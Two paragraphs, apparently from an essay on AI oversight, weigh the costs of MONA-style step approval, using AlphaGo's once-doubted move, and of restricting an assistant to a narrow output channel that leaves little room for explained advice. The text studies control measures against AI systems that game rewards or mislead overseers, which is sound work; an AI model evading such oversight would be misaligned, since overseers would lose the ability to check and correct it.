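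Even these uses give up some good actions that an overseer can't understand in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to understand each step in advance would probably not have approved it. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, whose mistakes people can still mostly detect and correct.

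A narrow channel would remove nearly everything useful from open conversation. A saver who asks why fund A is better needs reasons in words they can follow, but an assistant limited to a few bits could only choose among prepared explanations. A commenter under Ammann's post asked what fraction of economically valuable work allows proofs that an answer is both correct and unique. For personal advice, that fraction is probably close to zero, because two good advisers would rarely say the same thing.
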